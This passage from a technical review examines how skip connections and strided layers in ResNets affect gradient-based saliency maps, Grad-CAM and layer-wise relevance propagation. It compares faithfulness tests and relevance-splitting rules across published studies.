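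The size of the pooling window helps reconcile these findings with Grabska-Barwińska's advice. Max-pooling sends a window's whole gradient to the position with the largest value. The result is full of fine detail, but which position receives the gradient depends on the image. VGG-16 uses non-overlapping 2×2 windows, so each position belongs to exactly one window and none is favored by the window layout.

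The max-pooling layer in a standard ResNet has 3×3 windows and a stride of 2, so the windows overlap. The four positions in each 2×2 block belong to 1, 2, 2 and 4 windows, as in the strided convolution. If every position in a window is equally likely to hold the maximum, the expected gradient follows the same pattern. Max-pooling can therefore add a regular grid in a ResNet but only irregular noise in VGG-16. This is an inference from the two designs, and none of these papers tests it.

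A low-pass filter smooths out accurate patterns as well as misleading ones. In the original bottleneck block, for example, it would spread gradient onto positions that the block never reads. A filter applied at the pixels would also need a low cut-off to remove a grid that repeats every 16 or 32 pixels, which would blur small objects.

### Changing the strided layers and keeping the skip connections

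A more direct test is to change how a ResNet shrinks its feature maps without changing its identity shortcuts. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) came close to this test in *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time*, although they were studying a different problem, how to reconstruct an image from a network's activations. One method starts from noise and repeatedly changes the pixels until the activations match those of the original image. Each change follows an input gradient, so a pattern in the gradients appears in the reconstructed image.

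They compared an ordinary ResNet-34 with a version that shrinks its feature maps by bilinear interpolation, which takes weighted averages of neighbouring positions. Both networks had random weights. The reconstruction from the ordinary network contained noise, which they attributed to its strided convolutions. The evidence is an example picture with no measurement, as in Nie and colleagues' appendix, but here the two networks were meant to differ only in how they shrink their feature maps.

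The same paper points out that a 1×1 convolution with a stride of 2 passes gradient to only a quarter of its input positions, though in ResNet-34 the 3×3 convolution in the branch supplies gradient to the rest.

Another result in the paper fits this explanation but does not rule out others. The researchers reconstructed animal photographs from an early layer of ResNet-50 and used a second network to measure how similar the results were to the originals. With ResNet-34 as the second network, gradient descent scored higher than a method based on an image generator (0.974 against 0.954). With VGG-19, which has no strided convolutions, gradient descent scored lower (0.722 against 0.801). The paper attributes the difference to the strided convolutions that the two ResNets share, but they also share skip connections.

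Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) published the main study of saliency maps a year later. They used maps computed at hidden layers, where the checkerboard in ResNets is strong. Their first example has no skip connection, only a single 2×2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 and a stride of 2. Its gradient is −1 at one position in every four and 1 at the others.

They then tried three ways of removing the pattern from trained ResNets, each of which left the first convolution unchanged:

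- A bilinear surrogate replaces each strided convolution with two 3×3 convolutions of stride 1 and a bilinear reduction between them. Training adjusts these new layers until their output matches that of the layer they replace, while the rest of the network stays fixed.
- A backward hook averages the gradient over four copies, shifted by at most one row and one column. The network's predictions do not change, but the map is no longer an exact derivative.
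- A forward hook averages over the same four shifts in the forward pass, so the map is an exact derivative again, but of an altered network.

Averaging over the four shifts is the same operation as Kinoshita and Kiya's 2×2 layer, apart from its scale and the treatment of the borders.

Roughness is measured by total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring positions. The total variation in the table is for the plain gradient, averaged over four networks. The insertion and deletion tests used DeepLIFT, which passes back differences from a baseline input instead of derivatives, and their scores are averaged over hidden layers of three ImageNet networks. All changes are relative to the original networks, and a higher deletion score is worse.

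| Method | Total variation | ResNet-34 accuracy (originally 73.29%) | Insertion score | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear surrogate | −12.6% | 73.12% | +2.14% | +11.8% |
| Backward hook | −19.5% | 73.29% | +0.84% | +16.2% |
| Forward hook | −21.8% | 53.25% | −7.02% | +44.2% |

(The paper's conclusion gives the surrogate's deletion figure as 11.4%.)

In the example maps from ResNet-34, the checkerboard in the hidden layers disappeared with all three methods. Total variation fell less than this suggests because it also counts edges and irregular noise. The identity shortcuts were still in place, so they cannot produce the hidden-layer checkerboard without strided convolutions. The experiment does not show whether identity shortcuts make the checkerboard stronger. It also doesn't separate the effect of strided layers in the branches from that of strided layers in the projection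 shortcuts.

The deletion scores suggest that the checkerboard contains real information. Herdt and colleagues proposed that the original network depends on some positions more than others because of its strided convolutions, while the surrogate depends on them more evenly. Deleting a few highly ranked pixels would then harm the original more. The forward hook supports this for ResNet-34, since averaging neighbouring positions reduced its accuracy by 20 percentage points, but ResNet-50 lost only about 3 points. A similar layer improved the accuracy of Kinoshita and Kiya's networks, but those networks were trained with it from the start.

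The surrogate thus gives cleaner maps of a slightly different network. Its predictions are close to the original's, which may be good enough for a user who can deploy the surrogate instead, as the authors intended. But the smoother maps omit a real feature of the original network's gradients, which matters to someone who wants to know how that network works.

These results concern hidden layers, whereas Nie and colleagues saw their grid at the pixels. In the 2024 paper's ResNet-34 examples, the DeepLIFT maps at the pixels were smooth even for the original network, so the grid had evidently faded between the hidden layers and the input, despite the skip connections. The surrogate has therefore not been shown to fix the grid reported in 2018. The smooth maps do not contradict that earlier observation, because the two studies used different networks and mostly different methods.

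### An experiment that would separate the causes

Comparing four versions of one network, each with or without skip connections and with either strided or smoothed downsampling, could separate the causes. Some evidence already exists for each combination, but it comes from different networks and different measures.

| | Strided reductions | Smoothed reductions |
|---|---|---|
| No skip connections | Checkerboard in a small classifier (Kinoshita and Kiya) | No checkerboard in the same classifier |
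| Skip connections | Grid at the pixels (Nie and colleagues) and in hidden layers (Herdt and colleagues) | Smooth hidden-layer maps |

None of these studies compared all four versions of the same architecture, and it is uncertain whether anyone else has. The grid appears with random weights, so the experiment would need no training and little compute. Researchers could average the size of the gradient over many images and measure how strongly the average varies at the spacings expected from the strided layers, from 2 to 32 pixels.

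If skip connections can create a grid by themselves, the grid should remain when the reductions are smoothed. If strided layers create the grid and skip connections preserve it, both strided networks should have one, but it should be stronger at the pixels in the network with skip connections. If skip connections have no effect, the grids in the two strided networks should be equally strong. A fifth version, with smoothing only in the projection shortcuts, would show how much of the grid comes from the few blocks that contain them.

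The max-pooling layer and the first convolution would also need smoothing. Repeating the measurement after training would then show whether learned filters weaken or strengthen the grid.

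## 2018 onwards: tests of whether explanations of residual networks are faithful

A saliency map without grids or speckle can still misrepresent what a network's output depends on. Researchers test for this by changing the weights or the pixels. In such tests on ResNet-50, methods related to Grad-CAM score higher than the input gradient and integrated gradients, and the best methods that mask parts of the image score higher still. The input gradient scores higher on ResNet-50 than on VGG-16, which has no skip connections, but the networks differ in too many other ways for this to show that skip connections help.

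### Randomising weights or labels

Adebayo and colleagues ran their weight-randomisation test mainly on Inception v3, a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, none of which has skip connections.

They also trained networks on shuffled labels until training accuracy passed 95%, which is possible only by memorising the examples, and compared the maps with those from networks trained on the true labels. The input gradient changed substantially, and Grad-CAM's maps became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits. Gradient × input and integrated gradients often changed sign but kept the shape of the digit. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, which are zero in the background of these images.

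Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to ranking methods by the weight test. On ResNet-50 and two other networks, they compared it with an occlusion test, which blurs patches of the image in the order given by each map. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did badly in the weight test, but blurring patches in the order of their maps lowered the class probability much more than using maps from the input gradient, gradient × input or integrated gradients. The paper presents these results as curves, without summary scores.

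Noise explains part of the disagreement. The weight test often measures the similarity of two maps $A$ and $B$ by the structural similarity index,

$$\frac{2\mu_A\mu_B + C_1}{\mu_A^2+\mu_B^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2},$$

where the $\mu$ are means, the $\sigma^2$ variances, $\sigma_{AB}$ the covariance, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ small constants. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and the second factor nearly vanishes. Binder and colleagues proved that, for fixed means and no negative covariance, zero covariance gives the lowest expected similarity. A method can therefore do well because its maps are noisy, and shattered gradients are noisy in just this way.

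Randomising the top layers should also not completely change a faithful explanation, because the lower layers stay intact. If the output of the lower layers does not depend on a pixel, the network's output cannot depend on it either, whatever the weights above. The pixel's attribution should therefore be zero both before and after randomisation.

Large activations also tend to keep their influence. Suppose that a neuron receives $n_L$ large activations and $n_S$ small ones, with each large one at least $K$ times any small one, and that its new weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero. If the large group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the small group's contribution is at least as big is no more than

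$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right).$$

For $K = 10$ and groups of equal size, this is about 3%. If there are 100 times as many small activations as large ones, it rises to 25%. The result applies to a single neuron in any ReLU network. For a whole network, Binder and colleagues gave examples from VGG-16, in which they kept the layers up to the twelfth and randomised the rest five times. The LRP maps of three photographs still followed the same outlines and assigned little or no relevance to the same lake and grass.

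### Whether skip connections make explanations persist

Skip connections add to this persistence when only one layer changes. Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34 and found that, for three photographs, its 1,000 logits remained significantly correlated with their original values.

For the second convolution of the last block, they also split the LRP map into the part that came through the skip connection and the part from the residual branch. The skip connection's part barely changed, and although the residual branch's part changed a great deal, it was weaker, so the whole map looked much the same. The network's output had not changed completely, so a map that did would have been wrong.

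A rough calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the skip connection supplies 80% of the variance of a block's output, and the branch supplies the rest, uncorrelated with it. Randomizing the branch's weights, without changing the variance of its output, leaves a correlation of 0.8 between the block's old and new outputs. After three such blocks, the correlation is still 0.51. In a plain network, randomizing a single layer with mean-zero weights would on average leave no correlation before the ReLU, although the largest activations would still tend to dominate.

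The usual test is harsher because it randomises the final linear layer first. Each logit then becomes a random combination of features, with no reason to expect it to resemble the original. Skip connections can still preserve which positions are active, but not which class those positions support.

Measurements on whole networks show no consistent effect of residual connections on how similar the maps stay after randomisation. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, compared maps from trained and randomised networks on 100 ImageNet images. For the input gradient, the rank correlation was 0.096 in ResNet-50, 0.143 in a vision transformer (ViT) and 0.008 in ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. All three have residual connections. The correlation was 0.053 in VGG-16, which has none. If residual connections strongly preserved the maps, all three residual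 networks should have scored above VGG-16. For integrated gradients, the correlation was between 0.012 and 0.017 in all four networks.

A map can also stay similar when the calculation behind it has changed. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) treats a backward pass as a probability distribution over routes from the output to the input. The distance between two such distributions is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they share no route. This distance rose when the researchers randomised the first layer, then levelled off near its value for a fully random network as they randomised more. Yet on a vision transformer, one version of LRP still produced maps whose rank correlation with the originals was 0.454. The rule did respond to the weights, but adding up the routes at each pixel hid much of the response from anyone who sees only the map.

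### Which layer Grad-CAM should read

Most ResNets end by averaging the last feature map over its $Z$ positions and applying one linear layer. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$, the class score is

$$S = b + \sum_k w_k\,\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}.$$

The derivative with respect to $A^k_{ij}$ is $w_k/Z$ at every position, so Grad-CAM's average gradient for the channel is also $w_k/Z$. Before the final ReLU, its map is

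$$L_{ij}=\frac1Z\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}, \qquad \sum_{i,j}L_{ij}=S-b .$$

At the output of the last block, Grad-CAM therefore divides the score, excluding the bias, exactly among the positions. Selvaraju and colleagues derived this result, up to a constant factor, to show that Grad-CAM generalises class activation mapping, an older method for networks that end in this way.

For example, suppose a feature map has four positions and two channels, with activations (4, 2, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 4, 2), weights 2 and −1, and no bias. Each channel averages 2, so the score is 2 × 2 − 1 × 2 = 2, and the positions contribute 2, 0.5, −1 and 0.5. The final ReLU sets the −1 to 0, so the displayed values sum to 3. Software usually also rescales the map, which leaves only the relative sizes of the positive contributions.

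The division is among positions in the feature map, which is 7×7 in a standard ResNet with images 224 pixels wide, and it does not give exact values for pixels. The filter sizes in the torchvision version of ResNet-50 allow each position to respond to a region 427 pixels wide, which is wider than the image. Enlarging the map and laying it over the photograph assumes that each position depends mainly on the pixels beneath it. This assumption is more plausible if most of the gradient travels along short paths, but the map does not test it.

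In earlier blocks, the gradient varies by position, and Grad-CAM replaces it with its average over the channel. If a channel has activation 1 at two positions and the gradients there are 1 and −1, the average is 0 and the channel adds nothing to the map. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient would give 1 and −1.

Selvaraju and colleagues observed Grad-CAM's failure in the shallower layers of a 200-layer ResNet, using pictures of a cat and a dog. Grad-CAM located each animal correctly only when applied to blocks in the last stage. They saw similar trends in ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, but published only example maps, without scores.

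The maps changed little between neighbouring blocks, as one would expect if each block makes a small correction to its input. Localisation also got worse in shallower layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet, which have no skip connections, so this failure does not require them.

Grad-CAM users also have to choose where in the last block to compute the map. Grad-CAM's instructions refer to the last convolutional layer, which in a ResNet lies inside the residual branch, before the addition, so a map computed there leaves out what the skip connection carries. For example, at one position in a channel with positive weight, the skip connection might carry 3 and the branch might add −1. The block then outputs 2 there, which raises the class score, but a map computed from the branch has a negative value, which the final ReLU sets to zero.

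A map read after the addition, and after any normalisation and ReLU that follow it, gives the exact division. In the design that moves these operations inside the branch, one last normalisation and ReLU come between the final addition and the average, so the map should be read from their output. Selvaraju and colleagues did not compare maps read before and after the addition.

"Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization" measured faithfulness by correlating each method's heatmaps with the drop in the network's score when parts of the image were covered. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. These tests used VGG-16 and AlexNet, so they give no score for residual networks.

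### Scores on residual and plain networks

Møller and colleagues applied the insertion and deletion tests to four networks, using 1,000 ImageNet images. They set deleted pixels to zero and started the insertion test from a blurred image. Both tests plot the probability of the predicted class. The table gives the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, so higher values are better.

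| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ConvNeXt | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.396 | 0.296 | 0.158 | 0.325 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.397 | 0.313 | 0.332 | 0.456 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.484 | 0.502 | 0.321 | 0.254 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.532 | 0.253 | 0.336 |
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.395 | 0.468 | 0.506 |

Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM with different weights. RISE repeatedly covers random parts of the image and records how the score changes. Ra-NEM, the researchers' own method, trains a second network to produce rankings that do well on these two tests, which gives it an advantage on them.

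Integrated gradients were no better than the input gradient on ResNet-50 and only slightly better on VGG-16. Correcting for saturated units therefore seems to matter little for ranking pixels in these two networks, though it made a large difference in the other two.

The input gradient scored highest on ResNet-50 and lowest on ConvNeXt, both convolutional networks with skip connections, and in between on VGG-16, which has none. Networks differ in how strongly they react to missing pixels, and dividing each score by the best score on the same network roughly corrects for this. The gradient then reaches 65% of the best score on ResNet-50, 64% on the vision transformer, 56% on VGG-16 and 34% on ConvNeXt. The order hardly changes, and whether a network has skip connections still does not predict its rank.

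Results on the stability of the maps are also mixed. Møller and colleagues slightly altered 100 images and measured how much each map changed. For the input gradient, the change was 0.893 in ResNet-50 and 0.923 in the much shallower VGG-16, which would fit the finding that skip connections slow the shattering of gradients. The change was 0.846 in the vision transformer but 2.667 in ConvNeXt, which also has skip connections, so these connections do not guarantee stable maps after training.

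Removing fine detail from the maps helped only a little. The low-pass filter proposed in "Saliency strikes back" raised the input gradient's score from 0.294 to 0.308 and that of integrated gradients from 0.374 to 0.407. (The paper labels these figures as ResNet-50, but the unfiltered scores equal the averages over all four networks.)

*Playing the Network Backward* also tests explanations of ResNet-50, on 565 images from 50 ImageNet classes. LRP did best when the researchers removed the highest-ranked pixels. The paper's own method put slightly more of its attribution inside the object's outline, scoring 0.719 against 0.711 for the best version of LRP.

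The same study shows that these two goals can conflict on a vision transformer. The new method led on localisation, with 0.711 against 0.644 for the best earlier method, but it did worse than an LRP method designed for transformers when the researchers removed up to 20% of the image (7.48 against 6.43, where lower is better). The input gradient was poor on both measures, at 0.411 and 8.08. Agreement with an object's outline is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness, because a network may rely on the background, and a map that wrongly omits it can still score well on localisation.

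### How removing pixels can mislead

The outcome of a deletion test depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. In the toy network $S = x_1 + 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ at (1, 2), replacing $x_2$ with 0 raises the score, while replacing it with 1 leaves the score unchanged, so $x_2$ appears to matter only in the first test. Both results are correct, but they measure the effects of different changes to $x_2$.

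The choice of replacement can reverse a ranking. In Møller and colleagues' main comparison on ConvNeXt, which used a blurred image for insertion and zeros for deletion, integrated gradients beat RISE by 0.332 to 0.253. When they repeated the test with the same replacement for both, RISE beat integrated gradients with noise (0.266 against 0.138), zeros (0.267 against 0.191) and a blurred image (0.198 against 0.160).

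Networks also differ in how well they tolerate missing pixels. Møller and colleagues zeroed pixels in ranked order until the predicted class changed. With pixels ranked by integrated gradients, they had to zero 31% of the image for ResNet-50 and 53% for ConvNeXt. With RISE, they had to zero 24% and 44%. ConvNeXt tolerated more missing pixels under every ranking they tried, so its low scores in the table may partly reflect this tolerance rather than a fault in its gradient.

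Two networks with very similar skip connections can have very different insertion scores. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, divided ImageNet pictures into 64 regions and searched for the best order in which to reveal them. A simple search that adds the most helpful region at each step reached an insertion score of 0.841 on ResNet-101, but only 0.668 on the 101-layer ResNet in CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. This difference of 0.173 is larger than the 0.100 gap between the input gradient's scores on ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Training and the way a network turns its output scores into probabilities can therefore outweigh any effect of the skip connections in such a comparison.

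A map's texture also affects its score, as Grabska-Barwińska's control with maps from other images showed, so a speckled gradient map may score better than its faithfulness justifies. Texture may also have affected the deletion scores that Herdt and colleagues reported after removing the checkerboard pattern.

A deletion test can also favour a method that only finds objects. Most ImageNet photographs have one main object, and covering it usually lowers the network's score, whatever details the network used. Guided backpropagation preserves outlines and hardly depends on the learned weights, yet it did well in Binder and colleagues' occlusion test. An explanation that passes both the weight test and the deletion test has better support than one that passes only one, because noise can pass the first and an object detector can pass the second.

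Retraining on images with missing pixels, as Kim and colleagues did, makes such images familiar, but the test then applies to a different network.

### Comparing matched networks

None of these studies compares networks that differ only in their skip connections, and it is uncertain whether anyone has published one that does. ResNet-50 and VGG-16 also differ in depth, width, normalisation, downsampling and final layers, so comparing their scores cannot show whether skip connections make the gradient a better or worse guide to the effect of real changes.

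A suitable experiment would compare a ResNet of moderate depth with a copy that has no skip connections. Both networks would need the same width, normalisation, downsampling and final layers. Smoothed downsampling in both would keep grid patterns from affecting the result. Woerl and colleagues showed that maps vary greatly with the initial weights, so each network would need to be trained from many random starts.

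Accuracy is the hardest property to match between plain and residual networks. At 34 layers, He and colleagues' plain network had an error 3.5 percentage points higher than their residual one. A better classifier may also be more confident, which can raise its deletion score under any ranking. The accuracy gap should be smaller in shallower networks. Balduzzi and colleagues' linear initialisation could help a deeper plain network reach similar accuracy, provided both networks used it. Stopping the residual network's training early would also equalise accuracy, but the two networks would then be at different stages of training.

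Both networks should see images with blanked patches during training, so that the test images are not unusual. The researchers could then remove one patch $P$ at a time and compare the measured change in the logit with the change that the gradient predicts,

$$\Delta S_{\text{predicted}} = \sum_{i\in P} g_i\,(r_i - x_i),$$

where $g_i$ is the input gradient and $r_i$ the replacement value. In the toy network at (2, 1), replacing $x_2$ with 0 should raise the score by 3 according to the gradient, and it does. At (1, 2), the gradient misses a rise of the same size. Removing single patches avoids the accumulated damage of a full deletion curve, and correlating the two changes within each network reduces the influence of its overall confidence.

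Fading each patch into its replacement would show how large a change the gradient can predict. If skip connections distort explanations in this sense, the predictions should fail at smaller changes in the residual network. If skip connections mainly keep the gradients at nearby inputs similar, the predictions should fail at smaller changes in the plain network instead, and the difference should grow with depth.

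## 2020 onwards: backward rules that must divide relevance at an addition

A residual block outputs $y = s + m$, where $s$ comes from the skip connection and $m$ from the residual branch. The derivative with respect to $y$ passes unchanged to both $s$ and $m$, but LRP has to divide the relevance of $y$ between them. Conservation requires only that the two shares add up to the relevance of $y$, so the designer of the rule has to choose how to split it.

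### Three ways to divide one sum

Suppose the skip connection carries 3 and the branch carries −2 at one unit, so their sum is 1, and the relevance arriving there is also 1. The table shows three ways to divide this relevance between the skip connection and the branch, and what each would give if the branch carried −2.9 and the relevance were still 1.

| Division | Skip (3) | Branch (−2) | Skip (3) | Branch (−2.9) |
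|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the values | 3 | −2 | 30 | −29 |
| By absolute size | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Equal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Proportional division is the basic LRP rule applied to an addition, and it agrees with gradient × input. A relevance of 1 at a value of 1 corresponds to a derivative of 1, and multiplying the inputs 3 and −2 by that derivative gives shares of 3 and −2. The branch's share is negative because the branch lowered the sum. The other two rules give the branch positive relevance, although removing it would raise the sum from 1 to 3.

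The drawback of proportional division is that it can produce large relevances of opposite sign, such as the 30 and −29 that result from dividing a relevance of 1 between inputs of 3 and −2.9. This happens only if the relevance does not shrink along with the sum. When every layer follows the basic rule, a unit's relevance is its value times its derivative, so a sum of 0.1 with a derivative of 1 would receive 0.1 and pass on 3 and −2.9. But a rule that ignores the unit's value, such as equal division at the next block, can assign a large relevance to a sum near zero.

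The usual remedy is the ε-rule, which adds a small constant to the denominator. With a constant of 0.1 and a sum of 0.1, the shares shrink to 15 and −14.5, and half of the relevance is lost. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) warns that the maps can become noisy where the constant dominates the denominator. The γ-rule instead gives positive weights more influence, which makes cancellation less likely.

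### Positive rules and the loss of the later layers

Many LRP variants avoid cancellation altogether by passing on positive contributions only. The $z^+$-rule gives unit $j$ the relevance

$$R_j=\sum_i\frac{(w_{ij}h_j)^+}{\sum_k (w_{ik}h_k)^+}\,R_i ,$$

where $(\cdot)^+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Passing relevance back through a layer then means multiplying it by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues showed that long products of such matrices lose almost everything that the later layers put in.

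Their theorem concerns a sequence of non-negative matrices $A_1, A_2, \dots$ that approaches a limit. If no column of the limit is zero and no two of its columns are orthogonal, the product approaches a matrix of rank one:

$$A_1A_2A_3\cdots \;\to\; c\,\gamma^{\top}.$$

For any relevance vector $v$ from the layers above, the result is $c\,(\gamma^\top v)$, which always points along $c$. The later layers can change the scale or sign of the map, but not which pixels stand out. This happens because each new column of the product is a sum of the old columns with non-negative weights, so it lies inside the cone that the old columns span, and the cone narrows with every layer.

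To measure this in real networks, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at a late layer with two random vectors, passed both back by the same rule, and computed their cosine similarity at each earlier layer. A similarity of 1 means the rule has erased the difference between the two vectors. They call this measure cosine similarity convergence. They applied it to a small CIFAR-10 network, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using 200 images with five random vectors each.

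The similarity reached at least 0.99 for every modified rule tested except DeepLIFT. The basic LRP rule did not converge either, as expected, because it is equal to gradient × input. A variant that keeps some negative relevance, weighting positive contributions by 5 and negative ones by 4, converged less on VGG-16 but still considerably on ResNet-50. Its maps were noisy.

Maps from the converging rules were also nearly identical for the correct class and a random one. On ResNet-50, as on VGG-16, some methods produced maps that hardly changed with the explained class or the later weights, while maps from the other methods did change.

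Practitioners often use the basic rule for the fully connected layers and a positive rule for the convolutions. On VGG-16, this combination let the later layers brighten or dim coarse regions of the map, but not change the detail within them. It did not help on ResNet-50. A ResNet has only one fully connected layer, and its last feature maps are 7×7, so a few 3×3 convolutions are enough to mix relevance across the whole image.

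DeepLIFT avoids this convergence because it tracks positive and negative relevance separately and lets negative weights transfer relevance between them. When the researchers removed this transfer, the method converged as their theory predicted, although on ResNet-50 numerical errors made the measurement unreliable in the first layers.

### Why an identity term slows the convergence

The theorem excludes limits with orthogonal columns, such as the identity matrix, so relevance that travelled only along identity shortcuts would never converge. But a rule that sends some relevance through each branch adds a non-negative matrix to the identity, and the sum usually satisfies the theorem's conditions. The skip connection then slows convergence but does not stop it.

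A simplified calculation, which is not in the paper, illustrates the size of this effect. Suppose each layer has two units, and every branch returns three quarters of each unit's relevance to the same unit and one quarter to the other. The branch's matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 0.5, so it preserves the total relevance and halves the difference between the units. If the rule divides relevance equally between the skip connection and the branch, the second eigenvalue becomes (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. After the 16 blocks of a ResNet-50, the remaining fraction of the difference is $0.75^{16}$, or about 1 in 100, compared with about 1 in 65,000 without skip connections.

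The last column of the table gives the cosine similarity of two relevance vectors that started perpendicular, with coordinates (1, 1) and (1, −1) in a basis of the total and the difference.

| Share sent along the skip connection | Difference kept per block | Difference left after 16 blocks | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.000015 | 1.0000 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.010 | 0.9998 |
| 80% | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.93 |
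| 95% | 0.975 | 0.67 | 0.38 |

Under equal division, skip connections preserve over 600 times as much of the difference as a network without them would, but the two vectors still end up almost parallel. The later layers keep much influence only if the rule sends most of the relevance along the skip connections. The vectors should converge faster in real networks, since a ResNet-50 branch has three convolutions. If each convolution halved the difference, equal division would leave about 1/10,000 of the original difference.

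### Otsuki and colleagues: dividing relevance in ResNet-50

Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, treated the addition as the central problem. They compared equal division, which they call symmetric splitting, with division by absolute size, which they call ratio-based splitting. If $R$ is the relevance arriving at a unit, the skip connection and the branch receive

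$$R_s = \frac{|s|}{|s|+|m|}\,R, \qquad R_m=\frac{|m|}{|s|+|m|}\,R .$$

They used the $z^+$-rule inside the branches and the projection shortcuts. For 100 ImageNet images, they summed the relevance at three depths of the network, and each total matched the predicted probability.

This relevance concentrated too strongly on irrelevant spots to be used directly as the final map. A step called heat quantisation divides the range of values into eight equal bands and gives all pixels in a band the same value.

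The researchers tested the maps on 1,000 ImageNet images and, with a separately trained ResNet-50, on photographs of 200 bird species. The table gives the areas under the insertion and deletion curves on ImageNet, then the difference between the two areas on each dataset. Score-CAM resembles Grad-CAM but weights feature maps by their measured effect on the score instead of by gradients.

| Method on ResNet-50 | Insertion | Deletion | Difference | Difference, birds |
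|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, ε-rule | 0.095 | 0.083 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.052 | 0.062 | −0.011 | 0.006 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.056 | 0.063 | −0.007 | 0.006 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.115 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 0.028 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.497 | 0.126 | 0.371 | 0.453 |
| Score-CAM | 0.488 | 0.133 | 0.355 | 0.457 |
| Otsuki and colleagues | 0.563 | 0.018 | 0.545 | 0.582 |

The new method leads by a wide margin, but the test seems to give low scores to methods that highlight scattered pixels. Integrated gradients scores −0.011 here but scored 0.397 on ResNet-50 in the comparison by Møller and colleagues. That comparison started the insertion test from a blurred image, whereas this one starts from a black image, on which the first few hundred separate pixels look nothing like the network's training images. DeepLIFT, the only modified rule that passed the convergence test, also scores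 near the bottom.

Heat quantisation accounts for much of the lead. Otsuki and colleagues reported results with and without it for one version, where it raised the difference from 0.376 to 0.510. Grad-CAM scored about 0.376. Rounding only creates ties between pixels and adds no information about the network. If the software takes tied pixels row by row, the test inserts connected strips of the picture instead of scattered points. The paper gives no scores for the other methods with the same rounding.

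A further experiment varied how skip connections were treated. In two of the four versions, identity shortcuts received no relevance, so how relevance was divided mattered only at the projection shortcuts.

| Relevance for identity shortcuts | Division | Insertion | Deletion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Equal | 0.543 | 0.033 | 0.510 |
| No | By absolute size | 0.543 | 0.033 | 0.510 |
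| Yes | Equal | 0.553 | 0.036 | 0.517 |
| Yes | By absolute size | 0.563 | 0.018 | 0.545 |

Letting relevance through the identity shortcuts added 0.035 under division by absolute size but only 0.007 under equal division. The choice made no visible difference at the projection shortcuts. These results come from single runs without error bars, and the comparison omits proportional division, the only one of the three rules that agrees with gradient × input.

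The choice of rule inside the layers mattered more. When the researchers used the ε-rule after the eighth block and the positive rule before it, the difference rose from 0.545 to 0.644. The ε-rule preserves negative relevance in the later half of the network, which Sixt and colleagues had found crucial for avoiding convergence. But the insertion and deletion tests cannot show whether this is why the difference rose.

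When the method uses the $z^+$-rule throughout, every step is non-negative, so the rank-one theorem is directly relevant. Otsuki and colleagues did not randomise weights or compare maps for different classes, so their high scores could come from maps that only highlight the main object.

Division by absolute size also produced grid patterns in the maps, while equal division scattered relevance over the background. The paper does not explain either pattern, but the small outputs of residual branches might explain both. Dividing by size would send most relevance along the identity shortcuts, which copy any grid that a strided layer has created. Equal division would send half of it through a branch at every block, where the 3×3 convolutions would smooth the grid and spread the relevance outward.

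If so, the grid itself may have improved the deletion score, which was best in the version with the grid, because Grabska-Barwińska's control showed that fine texture alone can improve deletion scores. Deleting solid patches instead of single pixels would show how much of the 0.018 depends on texture.

By the paper's own standard, the method also failed on 31.1% of the images, where its score was no higher than Grad-CAM's average. Of the 100 worst maps, 40 covered too little of the relevant area, 25 covered too much and 35 highlighted the wrong place.

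### Relative LRP and upsampling artefacts

Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, avoided dividing by small numbers. Their rule multiplies a unit's relevance by each input's contribution and divides by the number of inputs instead of the sum of the contributions. With contributions of 3 and −2 and a relevance of 1, the shares are 1.5 and −1. With contributions of 3 and −2.9, they are 1.5 and −1.45, so the shares do not become very large as the sum nears zero.

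In exchange, the rule conserves relevance only up to a factor. This is a weak condition, because rescaling can make any relevance map with a nonzero total sum to the score.

They reported that the ε-rule overflowed on ResNet-50 after repeated divisions by small values. Preventing this required setting ε above 1, which spoiled the relevance maps.

Residual blocks needed separate treatment because, when Nyiri and Gibaru added the contributions from the shortcut and the branch, artefacts appeared wherever the two differed in magnitude. They traced these mostly to projection shortcuts, where the backward pass has to enlarge the map again and relevance can land on only one position in four. If the shortcut's contributions are much larger than the branch's, those positions stand out as a grid.

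Their remedy rescales the relevance on each route so that its total is the same at both ends of the block. If both routes start from the block's full output relevance, as the description suggests, they end with equal totals regardless of what each carried forward. Relevance is then divided equally between the routes over the whole feature map. The rescaling also brings back a division by a sum that can be near zero, and the skip connection is the one exception they name to their rule.

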